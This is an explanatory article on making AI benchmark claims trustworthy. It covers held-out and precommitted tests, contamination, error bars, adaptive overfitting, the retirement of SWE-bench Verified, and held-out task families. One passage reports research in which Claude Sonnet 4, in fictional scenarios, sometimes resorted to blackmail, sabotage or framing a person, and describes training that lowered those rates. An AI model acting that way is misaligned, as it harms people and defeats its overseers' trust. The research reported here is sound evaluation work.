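# Held-out and precommitted evaluation of AI capability claims

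## What does a benchmark score claim, and what can come between the score and the truth?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used by AI researchers to compare models. Most statements about what an AI model can do rest on benchmark scores, and often the company that built the model chose the benchmarks, ran them and published the results. Held-out and precommitted evaluation are meant to make the scores easier to believe. Held-out evaluation keeps the tasks from the developer, and precommitted evaluation requires the rules of the test to be recorded before anyone sees a result. Often a body outside the company also runs the test.

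Many people act on capability claims without testing a model themselves. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. Regulators also use these reports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and valid both inside and outside test conditions, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. Forecasters extrapolate from measures such as the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled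 human. Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a new model needs.

For nearly all these readers, the score stands in for something else. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance, and do not much care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

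### The target claim

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 80% on a benchmark of programming tasks. The score describes one run. The target claim, which is the statement someone uses the score to support, is broader. It might be that the model can do four in five of the programming jobs a customer would give it. How much broader the claim is depends on the model version, the population of tasks, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.

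Companies sell models under one name at several levels of reasoning effort and revise them after release, so the 80% may belong to a version that most customers will never use. The population of tasks is harder to identify, because a benchmark contains only a selection from it. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that AI benchmarks reuse, forbids calculators, and its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a high score on it is therefore weak evidence about problems with awkward numbers. Even the name of the benchmark can mislead. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to MATH-500, a selection of 500 of the 5,000 test problems.

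The harness is the software around a model in a test, including its prompts, tools, memory handling and limits. The budget is the computing time, text or money that the model may use on each task. The number of attempts can also greatly affect the score. A model with a 33% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would solve about 80% of tasks within four attempts, if the attempts are independent and the scorer counts any success (1 − 0.67⁴ ≈ 0.80). A buyer who needs the right answer on the first attempt would get it only about 33% of the time, even if the headline score were 80%.

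A grader may compare the answer with a key, run hidden software tests, or ask another language model for a verdict. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses a language model for some of its grading, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that nobody has published a comparison of that grader with human graders. If an agent scored 82% on WebArena, readers would not know how often a person would agree that the task was done.

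These conditions also determine whether a score measures the model's best performance or what an ordinary user will get. Measuring its best performance requires elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to score all models' outputs by the same criteria, but allows them to fit prompts to each model when the aim is to measure its capability. A score from a carefully fitted harness can reflect the model's best performance quite accurately but greatly overstate what a customer will get from a plain request.

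Published scores seldom come with enough detail for others to check them. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and looked for the few settings needed to rerun each test, such as the cap on output length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For tests of agents, which work through many steps with tools, every entry lacked the evaluation plan and the limits. Some of these details may have been lost in collection, since the database draws on leaderboards and automatic converters as well as direct contributions.

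### Held-out, precommitted and independent

A held-out test uses tasks that the developer has not had access to, so it could not have trained the model on them or tuned it against them. A precommitted evaluation is one whose tasks, settings, scoring and analysis were fixed and recorded before anyone knew the results. An independent evaluation is run and reported by a body outside the developer's control. A self-reported result is one that the developer produces and publishes itself.

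People tend to run these properties together, but a test can have any one of them and lack the others:

- **Held-out only.** A developer finishes a model in May and runs it on a mathematics competition whose problems came out in June. After reading the answers it decides to leave out the geometry questions, and it publishes the score itself.
- **Precommitted only.** A developer posts a plan that names a public benchmark, the prompt, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. It then follows the plan to the letter on questions that have been on the internet for years.
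- **Independent only.** A university group downloads the same public questions, tries several ways of scoring the answers, and picks one after seeing the results.

Real tests also combine these properties in different ways. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, describes an analysis of 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The analysis was independent of the developers, but they could have had the questions beforehand. (This hardly matters for the agency's purpose, which was to demonstrate statistical methods.) In July 2026, NIST started AITE, a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data in a closed environment (NIST, 2026), so its tests are held-out as well as independent.

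The three properties guard against different failures. Holding out the tasks protects against contamination, where test questions or answers reach the model in training or during the test. It also protects against adaptive reuse, where a developer uses scores on a test to decide what to try next and then reports a score on the same test. Precommitment stops people from choosing the rules after they know which ones favor the model. Independence takes the choice of harness and the decision to publish away from the party with the most to gain. A self-reported score may still be accurate, but the reader has less evidence that it is.

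### Sampling error and bias

Two kinds of error can separate a score from the truth, and only one of them gets smaller as the test gets longer. Sampling error comes from the luck of which tasks were on the test and how the model happened to answer them. If the tasks are independent random draws from the population in the target claim, and the model gets a proportion p of n tasks right, the standard error of the score is

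SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score. For a score of 80%, it is 4 points with 100 tasks, 2 points with 400 and 1 point with 1,600. So 80% on 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 88%.

The formula understates the standard error when tasks come in groups, because a second question about the same passage adds less information than a question about a new one. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping, compared with 0.44 before. A similar problem arises with a task family, a group of tasks so alike that learning to do one helps with the others.

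The right error bar also depends on what the score is used to claim. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and buyers usually care about generalized accuracy.

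Bias is error that pushes the score in one direction however many tasks there are. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70%, but its training data held the answers to a third of the test, and it now gets all of those right. Its expected score is 80% (a third at 100%, two thirds at 70%). On 100 tasks, the interval around 80% is wide enough to nearly reach 70%. On 10,000 tasks, the standard error is only about 0.4 points, so the developer can report a precise score that is ten points too high. Bias can also lower the score, as when a clumsy harness makes a model look weaker than it is, and adding tasks doesn't fix that either.

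Kearns suggests that, by the law of large numbers, using many separate benchmarks should improve the estimate of an ability, even if each benchmark has problems. This works when the benchmarks' errors are independent. If the same developer chose the harness for all the benchmarks, or the same web crawl put all their answers in the training data, the errors are in the same direction and averaging doesn't remove them.

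Bias can also enter when every printed number is correct. Sample selection determines which tasks, models, people or results enter the data, as when a developer runs twelve benchmarks and prints only the eight on which its model leads. Subsetting is reporting a score on only part of a test, as when a company drops the tasks its harness could not run and gives the success rate on the rest. Imputation is filling in a missing result with an estimated or assumed value, as when someone compiling a ranking enters a zero for a model with no published score. That zero may be badly wrong. For example, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the models Param2 and Krutrim-2 have no reported GPQA Diamond score, and that the public record does not show whether anyone ran the test.

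### Weighing two results

A reader often has a large self-reported test and a small outside one that disagree. There is a standard way to average independent measurements, which is to weight each by one over its variance. Treat a score as the truth plus a sampling error of typical size s plus a bias of typical size b. If the two errors are independent, the variance is s² + b², and the weight is

1/(s² + b²)

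In an invented case, a developer reports that its model scores 80% on about 700 tasks. The model scores 70% on 130 similar tasks that an outside group has kept private. The reader thinks the developer's figure could easily be off by 6 points for reasons other than luck, and the outside figure by 2, since outsiders also write faulty tasks and mishandle models.

| Result | Score | s (points) | b (points) | s² + b² | Share of weight |
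|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported, about 700 tasks | 80% | 1.5 | 6 | 38.25 | 34% |
| Held-out, about 130 tasks | 70% | 4 | 2 | 20 | 66% |

The smaller, held-out test gets about 66% of the weight, and the combined estimate is a little over 73%. Counting only sampling error would give the developer's test 88% of the weight and raise the estimate to almost 79%. Adding tasks to the developer's test would barely increase its weight. Even with an unlimited number, when s would fall to zero, the held-out test would still get 64%.

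These weights depend on b, which the reader has to judge because the scores alone don't determine it. If the reader puts the developer's b at 4.2 points, the two tests get about equal weight, and at 3 points the held-out test gets only 36%. To judge b, the reader can use evidence on how far scores fall when models are tested on fresh tasks, how much they move when someone else runs the test, and how selectively developers report them. The formula also assumes the bias is equally likely to raise or lower the score. A reader who expects self-reported scores to run high should first subtract the expected excess, then use b for the uncertainty about its size. The two tests must also address the same target claim, or the average has no clear meaning.

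### How often benchmarks meet basic standards

Psychologists call a test construct-valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. To examine how well the makers of language-model benchmarks attend to this, Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to code 445 benchmark papers published up to 2024 at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject. Among the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

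Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their tasks at random from a defined set, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. The standard error assumes random draws, so for most benchmarks even a correctly computed error bar omits some of the uncertainty about the target claim. The reader has to include that uncertainty in b.

These rates are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that appear in current model announcements.

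In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) sampled 40 technical reports by developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and used language models to code the reports and a script to check the quotations. Only 8 of the 40 reran the competing models under a single setup, so in most of the rest, differences between models' scores may partly reflect differences between test harnesses. Outside checks are also rare. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same model and metric, 94 of 181 groups of scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

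## Why does a test lose value once developers can see it?

A test that developers can see may produce inflated scores even when nobody intends to cheat. The model's training text may contain the answers. The developer may train the model on material that resembles the test. Or the developer may keep using the test scores to decide what to try next, until the model does better on those questions than on similar ones.

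### Answers in the training data

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it gathered from the web. If someone posts a benchmark with its answers, the developer's crawler may collect the file. Removing that file from the training data may not be enough. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. Test answers can also enter the training data indirectly, when a developer uses the output of another model that was trained on them.

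Many developers filter their data by deleting documents that share long runs of words with a test question, but this misses reworded questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) on reworded test questions raised its performance to the level of GPT-4.

One way to look for memorised answers is to reword the test and see whether scores fall. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and found close matches, with the correct answer, for 13.8%. In 100 other questions, they replaced the names of key people and things with indirect descriptions, and the average accuracy of six models fell by 7 points. This is weak evidence of memorisation,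 because the sample is small and an indirect question may simply be harder. Their estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores is weaker still, because they calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring the gain.

### Training material that resembles the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still prepare a model for the test. Suppose the benchmark consists of school word problems. The developer studies the published questions, generates thousands of new ones with the same format and kinds of steps, and trains the model on them, which raises its score. Some of the gain probably reflects better arithmetic, but the rest comes from familiarity with the format and won't help a customer whose problems look different.

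Whether this counts as contamination depends on the target claim. If the claim is only that the model can solve word problems in this format, the developer has just trained it for that task. If the claim is about mathematical reasoning, the score is too high. To check, Angulo and colleagues suggest that the tester choose, before scoring, a set of changes to the questions that should leave the required skill the same, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and then report scores on both the original and changed questions. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence that the model relies on the pattern.

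### Scores that steer development

Even a developer that never trains on the test or anything like it can overfit to it by looking at the scores. To see how much this matters, start with a single model that the developer fixed before anyone drew the questions. If the n questions are independent random draws, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score misses the true success rate by more than ε:

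P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

With 500 questions, the right-hand side equals 5% when ε is √(ln 40 / 1,000), or about 0.061. So with 95% confidence, the score is within about 6.1 points of the truth. (The standard error would give at most 4.4 points. Hoeffding's inequality is more cautious because it doesn't rely on a normal approximation.)

Now suppose the developer tests k models and wants all the scores to be accurate. The best of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) illustrates this with a cartoon about jelly beans and acne: test enough colors, and one of them will seem to be linked to acne. If the developer fixed all k models in advance, the chance that at least one score is badly wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances. This is the union bound:

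P(any error > ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

For 1,000 models and 500 questions, ε rises to about 10.3 points. That is a modest increase for a thousand attempts, because ε depends on k only through its logarithm. A million models would raise it to only about 13.2 points.

The bound fails once the developer uses earlier scores to choose the next model. That model now depends on the test questions, so its score is no longer a fair sample of its performance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly this can go in a competition where entrants submit yes-or-no answers to n questions and see only their overall score:

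1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the questions right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list is right slightly more than half the time, by an average of about 0.4/√n. The majority vote combines these small advantages while much of the randomness cancels out, so its score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n). For 500 questions, a normal approximation gives a score of about 60% after 100 random lists and about 79% after 1,000. The same method would still get 50% on new questions. The error after 1,000 submissions is therefore about 29 points, compared with the 10.3-point bound for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

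Developers keep the changes that raise the score and combine them. An experiment by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, resembles this process. They generated data with 10,000 variables and unrelated labels, then split it into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. A simulated analyst picked variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data. The analyst had used the holdout set only twice, to check the variables and to score the classifier, but the first use involved checking thousands of correlations.

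### Two ways to reuse a test

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which makes each use of the test reveal very little about its contents. The analyst can do anything with the training set but reaches the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each model, the program works as follows:

1. Compute the model's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, give the analyst the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
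3. If they differ by more, give the holdout score with some random noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, using differential privacy, a method of releasing statistics so that no single record has much effect on them. The analyst therefore learns too little about particular examples to fit a model to them. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of models an analyst can check may grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit the training set grows more slowly than the square of the holdout set's size. In their experiment with random labels, Thresholdout's reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. When they made 20 of the variables weakly predictive, the analyst could still find a good classifier. They used less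 noise than their proof requires, so the experiment does not directly test the guarantee.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler and made for public leaderboards. It gives an entrant a new score only if the latest submission beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. An entrant who submits a thousand random lists therefore sees very few new scores and has little to combine. In a simulation of the majority-vote attack with 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce.

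With k submissions and n test questions, the Ladder's error in estimating the best model so far is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Again k appears only in a logarithm, but the bound shrinks slowly as the test gets longer. Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times for ordinary sampling error. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness, which reduces that factor from eight to about 5.7.

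Both methods require someone other than the developer to hold the answers. A developer with its own copy of the test can score as many versions of its model as it likes and see every exact result. Neither method helps if the answers are already in the training data, because then even the first score is wrong.

### What happened on rebuilt tests

By the late 2010s, researchers had been competing on the same public image tests for almost a decade, so they had plenty of opportunity to overfit. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect by building new tests. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that programs must sort into categories. The team collected 10,000 new images using the original method, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and paying online workers to check the categories. They also collected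 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller test of tiny pictures.

Every model was less accurate on the new tests, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best model on the old ImageNet test fell from 83% to 72%. But the rankings changed little. That model came third on the new test, the model previously ranked fourth came first, and most models further down moved by no more than a place or two.

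Later models tended to lose less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if reuse had caused the drop, because their designers had more old scores to learn from. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool, selecting images by how readily workers had matched them to their categories. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original test on one version, 3.2 below on another and 2.1 above on the third, even though all the labels were correct. A drop on a fresh test therefore doesn't prove overfitting. Their data also can't rule out that reuse caused a drop of about the same number of points for every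 model, which would leave the rankings intact.

Language models brought a new risk because their developers train them on text from the web, which can include test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, examined this risk for GSM8k, a popular public set of school math word problems. They hired people to write 1,205 similar problems without help from AI and kept this new test, GSM1k, private.

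They also checked more directly whether the new problems were harder. People asked to pick the new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two older models, trained only on data from before GSM8k came out, did about equally well on both tests. Extra difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain any large drop in scores.

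Some models scored lower on the new problems than on the old test, by up to 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse at almost every size. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems, which would be expected if their makers had tuned them for the old test. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error on 1,205 problems is about 1.2 points, so an 8-point drop is well beyond chance, but a 1- or 2-point drop in a single model could easily be chance.

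The scores of the strongest models, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, hardly dropped. Their developers may have cleaned their data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. There was also little room for leaked answers to raise scores, because the best models already scored above 95% on the old test. A model that can solve 95% of the problems gains at most 5 points from knowing all the answers. On a test that the best models find hard, leaked answers could add much more.

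### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was such a test when it came out in August 2024. It has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood at the time, and must write a change that passes a set of hidden software tests. OpenAI built the set by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, and companies soon made it a standard part of model announcements. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same. It gave two reasons, contamination and faulty tests.

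To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solution and could vary its prompts to elicit memorized details. All three models reproduced details they were very unlikely to have produced by guessing. GPT-5.2 wrote a correct fix after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem and its solution, including line numbers. Because GPT-5 could have leaked the solutions in its prompts, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

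This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI was also reporting against its own interest, since one of the models was its own. But it did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, or how much recall raised the scores. The best clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter was added in a later version of the software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorisation could therefore produce a gain of that size if it explains most of the 31 successes, but OpenAI showed the model's reasoning for only one.

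The audit for faulty tests covered 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks with faulty tests are more likely to be in such a group. The figure amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362, but it is probably far below 59.4%. If no model could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best published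 result. Near that ceiling, a higher score could come from memory as easily as from better programming.

OpenAI recommended the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as an interim replacement. It found some contamination there too in its investigation, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete official solution. For the longer term, it called for privately written tests.

### What each defence stops

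Keeping the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified private would not have fully protected the benchmark, because the problems and their solutions came from public code. Angulo and colleagues generalise this point by sorting contamination into five types according to what reaches the model, and showing which defences fail against each type.

| Type | What reaches the model | Defence that fails | Defence that can work |
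|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, in any wording | Word-overlap filters, if someone has reworded it | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | The documents behind the question | Keeping the questions private | Control the sources, or require the model to combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks the model to predict | Controlling the sources | Ask about matters still unresolved when training ended |
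| Distributional | The general pattern of the questions | Writing new questions after training ended | Vary the questions, or generate fresh ones |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Every defence that concerns training data | Isolate the test and review what the model did |

For example, a hospital might write private questions based on published case reports. No model has trained on the questions, but any model may have trained on the reports and memorized the diagnoses. Temporal contamination is similar. A test may require a model to identify the gene that causes a disease from the evidence available in 2015, but the model trained on 2018 papers that reported the answer.

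A private test prevents direct contamination, and it can also prevent adaptive reuse if the developer gets few scores back. It makes imitation questions harder to produce, because the developer can't study the originals. Angulo and colleagues slightly understate these benefits when they conclude that a private test prevents only direct contamination. Their five types of contamination don't include adaptive reuse.

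Angulo and colleagues reviewed 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. They found that only 5% fully described their protection against direct contamination, and none dealt with all five types of contamination. The percentages are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

### Why benchmarks worked anyway

Public benchmarks nevertheless drove decades of real progress in machine learning. Moritz Hardt, who helped devise both the reusable holdout and the Ladder, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers put their test sets on the internet and ran them repeatedly while competing for better scores, although statistical theory required them to lock the sets away.

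Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models, and rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data, keeping it the same size as ImageNet but otherwise making it as different as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

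Researchers have suggested a few reasons why so much reuse did so little harm. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Recht and colleagues add that the models people actually build may be too similar for any of them to fit the test's quirks much better than the rest, though their data did not favor either explanation. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting to correct in a real photo-rating contest with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. When they recomputed its leaderboard with the Ladder, the rankings were almost the same as the originals.

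Hardt's argument supports claims that one model is better than another much more strongly than claims about how often a model succeeds. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the models' ranking stayed almost the same, but the leading model lost 11 points. A buyer choosing between two models could have ignored that loss unless they needed 80% accuracy. Developers face the same problem when they use a score to decide whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

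Hardt thinks even rankings are less reliable for language models. Each developer now trains on its own collection of web data, so a weaker model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking makes it even less stable, since adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. In his essay, he proposes correcting for unequal preparation by training every model on the same practice material just before the test. That would make the comparison fairer, but the scores would describe the specially prepared models, not the ones customers use. Outsiders could also do this only with models that developers allow them to train further.

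## Why hold out whole families of tasks and not only single questions?

A secret test may still contain only the kinds of task that the model has practised. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of repairs to programs that mishandle dates. An outside group then writes 100 new date bugs and keeps them secret. A high score is good evidence that the model can fix date bugs, but weak evidence that it can speed up a slow program, which the test did not cover. To find out whether the ability carries over to other kinds of task, the testers need a task family that the developer did not prepare for.

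### A ladder of novelty

Test tasks can differ from the training material by more or less, and the claim that a high score supports depends on how much.

| Test task | Example, after training on date bugs | Claim that a high score can support |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | A bug from the training data | The model can give this answer, perhaps from memory |
| Reworded question | The same bug, described differently | The model doesn't need the exact wording |
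| New question, known family | A date bug in another program | The model can do this kind of task |
| New family | A program that runs too slowly | The model can do kinds of programming it did not practise |
| New domain | A mistake in a legal contract | The ability extends beyond programming |

GSM1k, the private set of school word problems, is on the third rung because its writers imitated a public test. The rebuilt ImageNet test is on the same rung. These tests could detect memorised answers but not show whether a model could handle a different kind of problem.

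A task's rung depends on what the model trained on. The slow program counts as a new family only if the developer never trained the model on slow programs, and for most commercial models only the developer knows whether it did.

### How far training carries over

The usual way to hold out data is to split a benchmark at random and keep half of it back. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues tested this method in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), using Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data, and MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. They wrote variations on half of the puzzles, trained the model on those variations with worked solutions, and tested it on the original puzzles from both halves. Accuracy on the held-out half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as on the other half. Accuracy on a related set of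 detective puzzles stayed near 28%.

A developer who relied on the held-back half would have seen a gain of 20 points and might have called it better reasoning. The results on the detective puzzles suggest that the gain was narrower, but the puzzles are a weak check, because guessing would score about 24% and they may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. The pattern also varied between benchmarks, and on a set of logic puzzles the variations hardly helped. Variations on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, raised accuracy by 7 points on its held-back half and by almost 12 points on HumanEval, a separate Python benchmark.

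In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how models move from a known family of problems to a new one. They wrote 40 problem generators, each built around one mathematical strategy, and trained models from Alibaba's Qwen series on selected families. Training helped considerably with harder problems from the same family, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on an octagon. It helped much less when a problem combined two skills the model had learned separately, and hardly at all when the problem needed a new strategy.

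In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open-weight models with their versions from before reinforcement training, which rewards a model for correct answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains the training covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, with one model gaining 30 points in the domain it was trained on and losing 23 outside it. The team also trained copies of one small model on a single domain each. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped much with law or medicine.

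These experiments used fairly weak models and narrow training. A model trained on thousands of families may generalize much better to new ones, so the results justify testing new families but don't predict how current models will do on them.

Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where the model could get its way through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits,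 which covered other situations.

The team then trained the model on conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations looked much less like the test, but they produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on the audit.

For capability claims, the experiment is useful mainly because it shows that scores on a test can become almost perfect while scores on a held-out family don't improve. But it measured what the model chose to do. Claude could already refuse to blackmail someone, whereas a model that fails at algebra may lack the skill. Skills might carry over between families more or less readily than such choices, and this experiment doesn't show which.

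### Counting families instead of tasks

Families also affect the error bar, because a model tends to pass or fail the tasks in a family together. The correlation ρ between two tasks in the same family measures this tendency. It is 0 if success on one is unrelated to success on the other, and 1 if the model always solves both or neither.

Let v be the variance of the result on one task. With m independent tasks in a family, the variance of the family's total would be mv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of tasks, so the total becomes mv + m(m − 1)ρv. Dividing by mv gives the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys and *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

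design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. If 230 tasks fall into 80 families of about equal size, the average family size m is 2.875. With a within-family correlation ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 1.875 × 0.5 ≈ 1.94, so the 230 tasks are equivalent to about 119 independent ones. For a score of 80%, this raises the standard error from 2.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

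Adding tasks to existing families helps much less than adding new families. In this example, doubling the size of every family would give 460 tasks, worth about 136 independent ones, while doubling the number of families would give 460 tasks worth about 237. However many tasks the testers write for the original 80 families, they can never be worth more than 80/0.5 = 160 independent tasks.

Families of unequal size make the score less precise if every task has the same weight. Suppose 70 families have one task each and the other 10 have 16 each. The 230 tasks are still spread over 80 families, but they count as about 37 independent tasks because the ten large families dominate the score. Giving each family equal weight would raise this to about 85, though the score would then describe the average family rather than the average task.

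ρ varies a lot between tests. On three benchmarks, Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for grouping. If the groups were equal in size, his figures imply a ρ of about 0.54 for questions on the same passage in DROP, 0.28 for the same school problem in ten languages, and 0.09 for questions on the same passage in RACE-H, another reading test. So 0.5 is plausible for closely related tasks but high for looser groups.

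In practice, testers can get an error bar without estimating ρ, by resampling whole families:

1. Draw 80 families at random from the 80 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the tasks in each chosen family and compute the score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups, using any grouping the user supplies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to paraphrases. It words each question several ways and resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question should not be counted as separate questions.

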